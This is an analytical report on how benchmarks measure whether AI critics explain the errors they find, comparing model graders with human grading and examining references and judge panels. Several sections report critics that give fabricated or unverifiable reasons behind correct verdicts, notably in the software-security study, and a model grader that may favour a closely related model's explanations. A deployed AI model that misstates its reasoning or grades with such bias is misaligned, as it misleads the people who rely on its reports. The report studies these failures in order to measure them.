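The coding problems offer a partial test of this idea. MR-Ben counts each line of code as a step, and its programs average 32.5 lines, so a random guess rarely finds the error. If many wrong reasons came from lucky guesses, the share of located errors with wrong reasons should be lower for coding, and it is. Excluding GPT-4-Turbo, the 11 critics with published breakdowns located 214 coding errors and explained 184 of them correctly, so 14% of their explanations were wrong. Outside coding, the lowest share for any of these critics was 27%. Llama 3 8B's share fell from 61% outside coding to 14% on coding. This pattern is what guessing would produce, though it's possible that coding errors are easier to explain once found, or that GPT-4-Turbo graded those explanations more leniently.

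The fine-tuned Llama 2 found the right step for the wrong reason more often than random guessing would predict. It rejected 73.5% of the flawed solutions in MR-GSM8K, or about 1,155, and correctly explained the error in 99. Solutions there average 8.3 steps, so random guesses on the remaining 1,056 would hit the right step about 127 times. The model gave a wrong reason at the right step 228 times. Some of the difference could come from educated guessing, since favouring early steps might work better than choosing at random. But the model probably also detected many real errors and described them incorrectly.

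Another experiment in MR-Ben separates guessing from understanding more directly. Zeng and colleagues took 100 flawed solutions from each subject and told the critics that the solutions were wrong. A critic that could only guess would then locate more errors, because it would no longer accept any of the solutions, but it would correctly explain few of the extra ones. Llama 3 70B's score rose from 14.5% to 34.6% for locating errors and from 9.1% to 25.7% for explaining them correctly. These are gains of 20.1 and 16.6 points, so most of the extra locations came with correct explanations. Llama 3 8B gained 10.9 points on location but only 5.3 on explanation, which looks more like a mixture of understanding and luck. GPT-4-Turbo's scores hardly changed.

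### Whether explanations change the ranking

Zeng and colleagues claim that critics rank similarly on all three tasks in MR-Ben, and support this by noting that they saw no critic that was excellent at verdicts but unable to explain them. Their averages for 12 critics mostly support the claim. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.90 between verdicts and explanations and 0.87 between locations and explanations. It is only 0.63 between verdicts and locations.

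DeepSeek-Coder-7B causes much of the disagreement. It came last on verdicts, fourth on locations and ninth on explanations. Without it, the correlation between locations and explanations rises to 0.98, and that between verdicts and locations to 0.85. So the claim is roughly right, but its main exception is a critic whose location score is near chance, which matters to anyone using a location benchmark to choose a critic.

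Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, is a similar exception in MR-GSM8K. Without worked examples, Phi-3 ranked third of 14 critics on locations but sixth on explanations, while DeepSeek-V2 went from sixth to third. Phi-3 rejected 98.5% of the flawed solutions, but also almost 89% of the valid ones. A critic that rejects nearly everything has more chances to pick the right step by luck. Checking the critic's true positive rate would reveal this problem without the need to grade any explanations.

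### Frontier models and advanced proofs

The best evidence about recent critics comes from the university-level proofs in VerifierBench. Kong and colleagues scored 11 models twice, first on their verdicts alone and then on their locations and rationales as well. The second score lowered the average true negative rate (TNR) by 12.3 points and the average balanced F1 by 9.0. These are some of the results:

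| Critic | TNR, verdict only | TNR, full analysis | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, full analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5, high setting | 73.8 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

This compares a verdict with a full analysis, which gets one grade for location and explanation together, so it doesn't show how often critics reject a proof for the wrong reason. Partial credit also makes the drop hard to interpret, since the grader gives 0.5 for rejecting a proof for a bad reason and 0.75 for finding only the main error. If the second TNR is the average of these scores, as it seems to be, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting earned about 0.75 for each proof it correctly rejected (55.1/73.3). It could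 have found the main error every time and missed a smaller one, or given a perfect analysis half the time and a bad reason the other half. The proportion of correct rejections with bad reasons could therefore be anything from zero to about half.

Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 2.9 points when its reasons were also graded, so its reasons were usually good when it rejected a bad proof. But it rejected few bad proofs, so it had fewer points to lose. It may have caught mainly the obvious errors, which are easier to explain, while GPT-5.5 also rejected proofs with subtler flaws. Because GPT-5.5 was too strict, it may also have rejected some bad proofs for trivial reasons, which earns full marks only when the reasons aren't graded.

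On balanced F1, the two versions of GPT-5.5 tie for first when only verdicts count, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads when the full analysis counts too. Its 0.2-point lead is too small to mean much. Claude Opus 4.8 rises from last place to ninth, and the other models stay in the same order, apart from some broken ties. Kong and colleagues are right that verdict scores overstate how well critics understand proofs, but on this benchmark the overstatement is similar enough across models that it barely affects their ranking.

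### Judges and planted errors

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, measured wrong reasons in a simpler setting. They had GPT-4o rewrite 2,092 correct answers to introduce one error in each: a made-up fact, a reversed logical relationship, an overclaim, or the omission of an essential qualification, such as an exception to a legal rule. Seven models, acting as judges, saw each correct answer beside its flawed version, chose the better one and explained their choice in two to four sentences.

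Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded 100 explanations from each judge, all from cases where the judge had chosen correctly. It was told which answer was flawed and what type of error that answer contained. An explanation passed only if it identified the planted error, so general praise for the better answer and complaints about something else both failed. Of the 700 explanations, 78 (11%) failed. A person who reviewed all 78 thought 10 should have passed, which would lower the failure rate to just under 10%.

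This is lower than most of the shares from MR-Ben, but the task is easier. A judge that sees the correct answer can find the error by comparing the two answers, whereas an ordinary critic sees only the flawed solution. The judges also didn't have to name a step. They only had to choose the better of two answers, which random guessing gets right half the time.

The type of error seems to matter a good deal. The make-up of the sample the human reviewer checked implies that about 30 of the 78 failures involved omitted qualifications, while at most about ten involved made-up facts. Judges may find it harder to say what is missing from an answer than to point out what is false, and the same could apply to proofs that fail because of a missing argument.

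Li and colleagues also give results for 245 harder items, chosen because at least one judge had picked the wrong answer. Among correct choices, the share with a good explanation ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which would mean wrong-reason rates of 56% and 8%. These figures seem to rest on about a dozen explanations per judge or fewer. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of good explanations are far too wide to rank the judges, running from 11% to 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 25% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini.

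A critic that finds very few errors can have a low wrong-reason share and still be of little use. When GPT-4o-mini chose correctly on the harder items, 75% of its explanations were good, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o. But it chose correctly so seldom that it gave both a right choice and a good reason on only 20.3% of the items, compared with 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reason accuracy is therefore also useful for comparing critics, since its denominator includes the errors the critic never found.

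### Software and physics

The highest recent figure comes from software security. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* found that about 60% of models' correct verdicts on whether code was vulnerable came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. Two security experts read the explanations, which came from four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged 64 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable function and its patched version.

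In one example, a program frees the memory that holds a record, then tries to read the record's name for a log message. The model correctly reported that the program uses memory after freeing it, but it blamed an earlier line. A misleading comment had made it look as if another function had already freed the record. A developer who trusted the explanation would fix the wrong line and leave the real fault in place.

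The 60% is hard to reconcile with the paper's own breakdown. For three of the four models, between 19 and 28% of responses relied on unverifiable assumptions about code or conventions the model had not been shown, and no more than 2% cited outside knowledge such as past bug reports. The verdicts were right only 46 to 60% of the time on a two-choice question, so many of the correct ones must have been lucky, and a lucky verdict is unlikely to have a sound argument behind it. That would explain why the paper found flawed reasoning as often behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones. The result gives good reason to distrust explanations from critics that perform near chance, but it can't be generalized to a critic that reliably finds the right step.

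*KernelDiag* (2026) scores location and explanation separately for current systems. Each system has to name the function that caused a crash in the kernel, the core of an operating system, and explain what happened. GPT-5.2 rated the explanations. For all three systems tested, explanations agreed better with the actual fault when the system had named the right function, by 0.8 to 1.2 points on average. In one group of 205 wrong locations, the explanations averaged 2.3 for agreement with the fault but 4.0 for clarity, so systems could evidently write a clear account of the wrong cause. These averages don't show how many of the right locations had a bad explanation.

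Nobody seems to have published separate figures for how often a 2026 critic locates the error in step-by-step mathematics or science and how often it explains the error correctly. The physics solutions collected by Yeadon and colleagues do allow a guess. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight critics, from older open models to Claude Fable 5, and asked each for a verdict, the first wrong step and a confidence level, but no explanation. Without access to the correct answer, the critics correctly identified the first wrong step in 26.1% of the flawed solutions on average.

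Yeadon and colleagues corrected this for luck. They calculated what each critic would have scored if it had flagged the same solutions but picked the steps at random, then worked out how far its actual score exceeded this:

Skill = (actual score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

The average skill was 0.20, which implies a chance score of about 8%. If critics either understand an error or guess, they understood about 20% of the errors and located another 6% by luck. About a quarter of their correct locations would then lack a sound reason, even if they perfectly explained every error they understood. The share could be higher if they also misdescribed errors they had noticed, and it is probably lower for the strongest critics, which have less need to guess.

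## How accurate the graders of explanations are

Most published figures for how often critics give the wrong reason for an error depend on a model's judgment of the explanations. People have to grade some of the same explanations to find out how reliable that judgment is.

### GPT-4-Turbo against hand grading

The most detailed comparison comes from MR-GSM8K, where Zeng and colleagues read every explanation that came with a correctly located error. GPT-4-Turbo, in its November 2023 version, then graded the same explanations against the experts' references:

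| | People judged it correct | People judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo passed it | 960 | 218 |
| GPT-4-Turbo failed it | 82 | 408 |

The grader and people agreed on 1,368 of the 1,668 explanations, or 82%. People judged 62% of the explanations correct, so a grader that passed every explanation would have agreed with them 62% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, is about 0.60.

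The grader was more likely to pass a wrong explanation than to fail a correct one. It passed 218 of the 626 wrong explanations, a false-pass rate of 35%, and failed 82 of the 1,042 correct ones, a false-fail rate of 8%. Of the 1,178 explanations it passed, 19% were wrong.

The seven critics together located 1,692 errors, but the table is missing 24 of their explanations. The three specialized math models gave exactly 24 wrong explanations, so the table probably leaves those out. Including them would only lower the false-pass rate from 35% to 34%.

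### Leniency towards the strongest critic

These averages hide large differences between critics. GPT-4-Turbo passed 732 of GPT-4's explanations, but people judged only 677 of them correct. Even if the grader passed every correct one, the other 55 passes must have gone to wrong explanations. The same subtraction gives a minimum for each critic:

| Critic | Correct, by hand | Passed by GPT-4-Turbo | Wrong, by hand | Wrong but passed, minimum | Wrong but passed, estimate |
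|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 677 | 732 | 146 | 55 (38%) | 108 (74%) |
| Claude 2 | 185 | 224 | 146 | 39 (27%) | 54 (37%) |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 70B | 99 | 139 | 228 | 40 (18%) | 48 (21%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 73 | 73 | 106 | 0 (0%) | 6 (5%) |

The real numbers of false passes must be higher overall than the minimums, which assume that the grader never failed a correct explanation. It did so 82 times, and each of those false fails implies one more false pass for the same critic, because the totals are fixed. The last column shows that if the grader wrongly failed 8% of every critic's correct explanations, it passed about three-quarters of GPT-4's wrong explanations and almost none of GPT-3.5's.

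The estimates are rough, and the minimums alone don't prove that the grader treated critics differently. If all 82 false fails had been Llama 2's, the grader would have passed 122 of its 228 wrong explanations, or 54%. But it would also have failed 82 of Llama 2's 99 correct explanations and none from any other critic, which is hard to believe.

Because the grader is lenient, it would make most of these critics look better at explaining errors than hand grading does. GPT-4's wrong-reason share would fall from 18% by hand to 11% with the grader, Claude 2's from 44% to 32%, and Llama 2's from 70% to 57%. GPT-3.5's would stay at 59%.

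One possible reason is that GPT-4 writes more persuasively, so its wrong explanations look more like the reference. They may also be closer to the truth, which would make them harder for anyone to grade. Self-preference is also possible, since GPT-4-Turbo is closely related to GPT-4 and may share its misreadings. The totals aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

### Why the overall score hardly moved

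Zeng and colleagues defend the model grader by noting that its MR-Scores are almost the same as those from hand grading. GPT-4 scores 51.2 with the model grader and 49.5 by hand, Claude 2 scores 20.3 and 19.1, and Llama 2 scores 11.8 and 10.5. Both methods rank the critics in the same order.

This is true, but MR-Score is built in a way that makes the grader's errors hard to see. Only the explanations depend on the grader, and they have a weight of 0.5, so:

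Change in MR-Score = 0.5 × (false passes − false fails) / all flawed solutions

For GPT-4, that is 0.5 × 55/1,573, or 1.7 points out of 100. The subtraction lets mistakes in one direction cancel mistakes in the other. The denominator includes all the errors the critic didn't locate, which the grader never had to judge. The 0.5 weight then halves the result.

The grader and people can give a model similar scores even when the grader makes many mistakes. GPT-3.5's score is the same from both, which would happen if the grader made no mistakes, but also if it made 20 false passes and 20 false fails. Llama 2's score is only 1.3 points higher from the grader, although the grader credited it with 40% more correct explanations than people did.

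GPT-4-Turbo is probably good enough to rank critics as far apart as these, but it isn't good enough to measure how often a critic gives a wrong reason. It would count 91 wrong explanations from the critic GPT-4, which actually gave 146.

### Ninety-two out of a hundred

For MR-Ben, Zeng and colleagues checked the grades that a newer GPT-4-Turbo, from April 2024, gave to 100 explanations drawn at random from all seven subjects. They agreed with 92 of the grades (95% confidence interval about 85% to 96%).

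Agreement was perfect on the 21 explanations in biology and the 12 in medicine. It was lowest in mathematics, at 10 out of 13, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 92%. The slides that Zeng and colleagues used to present MR-GSM8K give an agreement rate of 92%, but that appears to be MR-Ben's figure, since the data for MR-GSM8K give 82%.

How impressive 92% agreement is depends on how many of the 100 explanations were correct. In a larger set of 1,436 explanations from MR-Ben, GPT-4-Turbo passed 1,241, or 86%. If the 100 were similar, a grader that always passed would have agreed with people about 86 times, which is inside the confidence interval. But if the 100 came from all the critics in proportion to the errors they located, about 64% would have passed, and 92% would be much better than always passing. The paper doesn't say which critics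 wrote the 100 explanations.

The same uncertainty affects the false-pass rate. Suppose the eight disagreements were four false passes and four false fails. If 14 of the 100 explanations were wrong, the grader passed 4 of those 14, or 29%, which is not much better than the 35% in MR-GSM8K. If 36 were wrong, it passed only 11% of them.

The check may also have overstated the grader's accuracy. Zeng and colleagues write that they examined whether GPT-4-Turbo had scored each explanation correctly, which suggests that they could see its grades. Someone who sees a grade may accept it in a borderline case where they would have given a different one themselves.

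### Three graders on the same explanations

Zeng and colleagues also gave the 1,436 explanations to two other graders, a DeepSeek-Coder model and Qwen2-72B:

| Grader | Passed | Failed | Failed in coding | Failed in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1,241 | 195 | 55 of 138 | 140 of 1,298 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1,298 | 138 | 38 of 138 | 100 of 1,298 |
| Qwen2-72B | 1,287 | 149 | 39 of 138 | 110 of 1,298 |

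MR-Ben describes the three graders as clearly consistent and says that the choice of grader changes MR-Score by less than 1%. But this comparison uses totals, and two graders can fail the same number of explanations without failing the same ones. In logic, GPT-4-Turbo failed 16 of 208 explanations and DeepSeek-Coder failed 15, so they could have disagreed about as few as 1 or as many as 31. Given the totals for all seven subjects, these two graders could have agreed on anywhere from 77% to 96% of the explanations.

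The totals are more useful for checking self-preference, because GPT-4-Turbo almost certainly wrote the explanations itself. The paper doesn't name the critic, but the proportions match GPT-4-Turbo's published results in every subject except coding. In physics, for example, the grader passed 137 of 152 explanations, or 90.1%. Dividing GPT-4-Turbo's reason accuracy in physics (38.38%) by its step accuracy (42.58%) also gives 90.1%.

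GPT-4-Turbo was therefore harsher on its own explanations than the other two graders were. Outside coding, it failed 10.8% of them, while DeepSeek-Coder failed 7.7% and Qwen2-72B failed 8.5%. This is evidence against GPT-4-Turbo favouring its own work, and makes persuasive wording or subtler mistakes a likelier reason for its leniency towards GPT-4. The evidence isn't decisive, because the other two graders may be lenient with every model. Without human grades for the same explanations, nobody can tell which of the three was most accurate.

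The graders differ most on coding, where GPT-4-Turbo's wrong-reason share would be 40% by its own grading but 28% by that of either other model. The 40% is hard to reconcile with MR-Ben's published results, in which GPT-4-Turbo located 83 of 164 coding errors and correctly explained all 83. The comparison of graders has the same 83 passes but also 55 failures. Those 55 explanations may be for errors that GPT-4-Turbo put on the wrong line, or the published location score may be too low. Either way, the benchmark's coding results need caution, including the finding that other critics explained only 14% of their located coding errors wrongly.

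### Newer graders

Kong and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b agreed with people 96.7% of the time on VerifierBench, a higher rate than GPT-4-Turbo's. Either the newer model or the different task could explain the improvement.

Some grades in VerifierBench don't require judging an explanation. A critic that accepts an invalid proof gets zero whatever it writes, so a grader is unlikely to get that grade wrong. If half the analyses in a check were of this kind, all the disagreements would fall in the other half, and 96.7% agreement overall would mean 93.4% agreement on the analyses that required close reading. As with MR-Ben, the figure would be more informative if the proportion of good and bad explanations were reported with it.

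In Li and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, the human reviewer disagreed with 10 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 78 failing grades (13%). The disagreement rate for GPT-4-Turbo's failing grades on MR-GSM8K was 17% (82 of 490).

Reviewing only the explanations a grader failed can't reveal false passes, though, and those matter more when the grader passes almost everything. If 5% of the 622 explanations that Claude passed were bad, that would add 31 to the 68 confirmed bad ones and raise the overall share of bad explanations from just under 10% to about 14%.

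### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If researchers know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can try to correct for it. Epidemiologists do the same with imperfect medical tests. The explanations a grader passes are a mixture of correct ones that it rightly passed and wrong ones that it shouldn't have:

Observed pass rate = true rate × true-pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

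Here the true rate is the share of explanations that are really correct, and the true-pass rate is the share of correct explanations that the grader passes. Rearranging gives:

True rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

For GPT-4-Turbo on MR-GSM8K, the true-pass rate was 960/1,042, or 0.921, and the false-pass rate was 218/626, or 0.348. It passed 732 of GPT-4's 823 explanations, or 0.889, so the correction gives:

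(0.889 − 0.348) / (0.921 − 0.348) = 0.94

People judged 82% of GPT-4's explanations correct. The grader's uncorrected figure was 89%, so the correction moved it further from the truth. It does no better on most of the other critics:

| Critic | Correct, by hand | Passed by the grader | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| Claude 2 | 56% | 68% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 70B | 30% | 43% | 13% |
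| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 41% | 10% |

The correction raises the average error from about 8 points to about 15, and only Claude 2's figure improves. The formula necessarily returns the exact human figure when applied to all the explanations together, but it fails for individual critics because it assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes whoever wrote the explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was much more lenient than average towards GPT-4, so the formula removes too few of GPT-4's false passes. It was much stricter than average with GPT-3.5, so the formula removes more false passes than there were.

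In extreme cases, the corrected share of correct explanations is an impossible number. The grader passed only 7 of the 22 explanations by MetaMath-70B, one of the specialized math models, and the corrected share is −5%. It passed the explanations by OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger critic from 2024, for 96% of the errors that o1-preview located, and the corrected share is 107%.

People can correct for the model grader's mistakes by measuring them separately for each critic, but this can take more work than the grader saves. Estimating a false-pass rate of 35% to within ten points takes nearly 90 wrong explanations. Only 18% of GPT-4's explanations were wrong, so people would have to grade about 500 to find that many. If they instead graded a random 200 without the model grader, they could estimate the share of GPT-4's explanations that were wrong to within about five points.

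### What human grading costs

Zeng and colleagues used a model grader for MR-Ben because they estimated there would be 138,000 items to grade, or about 6,000 solutions times 23 critics. At ten minutes each, that would be 23,000 hours of work.

The actual work would be far smaller, because an explanation needs grading only if the critic found the right step. MR-Ben has roughly 3,400 flawed solutions, and the 12 critics with detailed results located an average of 17% of the errors. If the other critics were similar, there would be about 13,000 explanations to grade. At ten minutes each, that is around 2,200 hours, or a little over a year's work for one person, though many biology items would take much less time. Grading the explanations of one additional average critic would take under 100 hours. This would be expensive for a university group, but a company that wants to know whether its own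 critic can be trusted could afford it.

Careful human grading is also tiring. Zeng and colleagues found the original annotation of MR-GSM8K exhausting and harder than expected. Some questions were ambiguous, especially those rewritten to ask for a quantity given in the original problem. Many annotators were not native English speakers, so the team had ChatGPT translate the problems into Chinese, then translated the annotators' explanations back into English. ChatGPT sometimes left out critical information, so the annotators kept the English originals to check when in doubt.

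Human graders can notice problems that a model grader with a fixed reference is likely to miss. While grading the critics' explanations, Zeng and colleagues cleaned up questions whose labelled step or reference explanation was wrong.

### Whether people agree with each other

Agreement rates measure a grader's accuracy only if the human grades are correct. If people are wrong about 8% of explanations, a perfect grader would agree with them only 92% of the time. Human mistakes may therefore explain some of the 300 disagreements on MR-GSM8K, but they can't plausibly explain all of them. If people were wrong about 5% of the explanations and the grader was right about all of those, the grader would still have made 217 mistakes, an error rate of 13%.

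The best way to settle this would be to have two people grade the same explanations independently. The agreement rates for MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben are all between people and a model, with none between two people. The verdicts and step numbers from the two annotators who labelled each solution were compared, but that is little evidence of whether they would pass the same explanations.

An example in MR-GSM8K shows how two careful people could disagree. Maggie's oven reaches 468 degrees when set to 450, and it is always off by the same percentage. She needs 520 degrees for a recipe. The oven runs 4% too hot, so she should set it to 520/1.04, which is 500. The solution under review starts by subtracting 468 from 520 to find the oven's error, and eventually gets 1,000.

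MetaMath-70B correctly identified the first step. In its explanation, the student's mistake was subtracting the actual temperature from the temperature "it should be", and the correct approach was to find the percentage by which the oven is off. Zeng and colleagues present this explanation as sensible, and the advice to find the percentage is right.

A stricter grader might fail the critic's explanation. Subtracting the intended temperature from the actual one is a good way to start, since 468 − 450 is 18, and 18 is 4% of 450. The student's mistake was to compare 468 with 520, which is the temperature for a different recipe. The critic objected to the subtraction and never mentioned the wrong number. People need to agree on how much of the misunderstanding a correct explanation has to identify before they can measure how well a model applies that standard.

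## Whether a written reference removes the circularity

There is a reason to expect graders of explanations to make mistakes, even careful ones:

1. Location labels are attractive because a program can compare two step numbers, so nobody has to judge anything.
2. An explanation is free text, so a person or a model has to judge it.
3. The grader must be able to tell a real flaw from an invented one, or it will pass anything that sounds plausible.
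4. The benchmark exists to measure exactly this skill in critics, because people doubt that models have it.

A model's grades are then only as trustworthy as its ability to diagnose errors, which is the skill in doubt. This circularity is a problem because the grader may be bad at diagnosing errors, or it may be good in general but miss the same things as the critic.

Blind spots that a grader shares with the critic can distort the critic's score more than the same number of unrelated mistakes. Suppose a critic explains 100 errors, 80 of them correctly, and the grader judges 80% of the explanations correctly. If the grader's mistakes are independent of the critic's, it passes 64 correct explanations and four wrong ones, so the critic appears to be right 68% of the time. If the grader instead misjudges exactly the 20 explanations that the critic got wrong, it passes all 100, and the critic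 appears to be right every time.

A written reference could help with both worries, because the grader only has to compare two descriptions and can read about a flaw it would have overlooked.

### Comparing is easier than finding

The best evidence for this comes from Kong and colleagues, who used gpt-oss-120b both as a critic and as the grader. As a critic, it came second to last of 11 models, with a balanced F1 of 47.9 when its full analysis counted, and it accepted 61% of the invalid proofs. It was also poor at writing proofs, scoring 2.2 out of 100 on problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. But when given the experts' annotations, it graded critiques by much stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and almost always agreed with people.

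The F1 score and the agreement rate are on different scales, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The 47.9 also comes from gpt-oss-120b grading its own critiques, though its verdicts, which need no grader, were nearly as bad. Even so, it's hard to explain this result unless comparing is much easier than finding. The agreement rate can't establish whether the annotations were right.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested the effect of a reference more directly. They had models grade answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and compared the grades with those of human analysts. On questions that GPT-4o had itself answered wrongly, its agreement with the analysts was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect. A reference written by a person raised this to 0.67. On questions GPT-4o could answer, such a reference raised agreement only from 0.46 to 0.59,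 so it helped more when GPT-4o didn't know the answer. The analysts had read the same references, which probably accounts for some of the agreement. Grading answers is also simpler than grading explanations of an error.

If a model writes the reference, the circularity returns. A reference that GPT-4o wrote for itself hardly helped with the questions it had got wrong, raising agreement only to 0.24. Krumdick and colleagues also checked 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 made a sign error in its reference, got zero and concluded that the three points lie on a line.

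Some of the benefit of a reference may come just from giving the grader something specific to check. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* tested gpt-oss-120b on research-level proofs without a reference. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged one proposed error at a time. These tests rank different things, so the comparison is loose, but it supports the claim by Shao and colleagues that auditing a complaint is easier than searching a proof.

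### Errors missing from the reference

A reference can cover only what the people writing it are able to label, and models already do some of the labeling. Yeadon and colleagues used labels from debating models alongside the physicists' own, and 63 of their 237 solutions had no human label.

Experts can also find one correct explanation and miss another. Suppose a solver has to find the smallest value of (x + 1/y)(y + 4/x) for positive x and y. In step 3, the solver applies the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to each bracket. The first bracket is at least 2√(x/y) and the second is at least 4√(y/x), so the product is at least 8. The solver concludes that the minimum is 8, but it is 9.

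The expert's reference points out that the first bracket reaches its bound only when xy = 1 and the second only when xy = 4, so the product never reaches 8. Three critics flag step 3:

| The critic's explanation | Correct? | Same as the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| The bounds need xy = 1 and xy = 4, which can't both hold | Yes | Yes |
| The product expands to 5 + xy + 4/(xy), which is at least 9, so it can't be 8 | Yes | Debatable |
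| The inequality doesn't apply because x and y may be different | No | No |

A strict grader fails the second critic for not mentioning the two conditions, and so gives a correct explanation the same mark as a false one. If a critic used the expansion for 30 out of 100 errors like this, its wrong-reason share would be 30% even though everything it wrote was true. A lenient grader passes the second critic because both accounts show that the product can't equal 8, but might also pass a critic who wrote only that 8 is too small, which is true but explains nothing. To decide which explanations should pass, the grader has to understand why the solver's argument fails, which the reference was supposed to make unnecessary.

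The expert could add the expansion to the reference, but another critic might find a third correct explanation. This happens often in open-ended tasks. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations that scientific papers don't acknowledge. The paper examined 100 of the system's outputs that matched nothing in the reference set. The paper judged 27 to be real limitations that nobody had recorded, and only 13 to be plainly incorrect.

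*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) gives a more extreme case. It tested whether judges could spot a known false claim in answers based on source documents. Human reviewers examined 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though the false claim was absent. None was a real false alarm, and in 22 the judge had found a different error. The proportion of unfair failures is probably lower in mathematics, because a critic explaining one step of a calculation has less room for alternatives. But these results make it unsafe to treat every explanation that doesn't match the reference as wrong.

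Code review studies have tried two ways of handling valid comments that the reference omits. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports how many known defects its reviewers found, but not what share of their comments were right, because an unmatched comment may be valid. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) classes a comment as "plausible" if it matches no human comment but is factually correct and reasonable. This is fairer to the critic, but someone has to decide without a reference whether the comment is correct, so the original problem remains for comments the reference doesn't cover.

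A mistaken reference does more direct harm. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) studied judges, models that check the values an AI agent enters into software tools. When the researchers replaced the correct value in a reference with a wrong one, the judges' acceptance rate on two benchmarks fell by 15 to 57 percentage points for correct values and rose by 20 to 58 points for wrong ones. Kong and colleagues explicitly tell their grader to defer to the annotation. This stops the grader from substituting its own bad judgment, but it also means an expert's mistake goes directly into the critic's score.

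*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it gives one of many. In one test, a reference answer raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. In a summary-checking task, a reference summary led the judge to mark more correct sentences as wrong, though by one of the two scoring methods this increase could have been due to chance. Error explanations fall somewhere in between, because an arithmetic slip has more or less one correct explanation, while a gap in a proof can have several.

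### Graders that make the same mistakes

A shared blind spot matters less when the reference describes the flaw, since the grader doesn't have to notice it. Without a reference, researchers often take a majority vote of several judgments. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if at least two of three judgments by GPT-5.5 pass it. Voting works well if the judges make unrelated mistakes, but several studies from 2026 found that their mistakes are related.

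Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. They converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

Effective judges = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The errors in ten judgments from small open models had a correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

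Choosing frontier models from different companies didn't make their errors more independent, since they were about as correlated as three Gemini models. Adding weaker models did, because their errors had little correlation with the frontier models' errors. The mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. Easing one of the two worries therefore makes the other worse, because the judges least likely to share a strong critic's blind spots are also the least competent.

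Unanimous agreement among judges is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, only slightly more than the 71.8% its best member scored alone.

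Even a very different kind of judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studies models that return only probabilities, not text. On the most confident errors of one such model, Jev, ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. Human raters had disagreed on most of these items, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion.

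None of these studies had models grade error explanations against a reference, so the exact figures don't apply here. But the studies are a good reason not to treat a majority vote among graders as confirmation. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges on a small set of trusted examples, which requires someone who knows the right answers.

### When the work is beyond the experts

If no expert can diagnose an error, there is no reference to compare the critic's explanation with. An audit like DeepSeek's is still possible, but then nothing protects it from the auditor's incompetence or blind spots.

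Planted errors come with a reference, and the person planting them needs to know only that the original was right. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested systems on 100 errors planted in research papers. All of the systems struggled with errors of omission, and all of them missed the same seven errors. The test couldn't measure false alarms, and it is unclear how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones. If natural errors are more often omissions, the scores overstate how well the systems would do on them. When a model has written a proof that no expert can follow, people can't be sure that it was sound before they planted an error in it.

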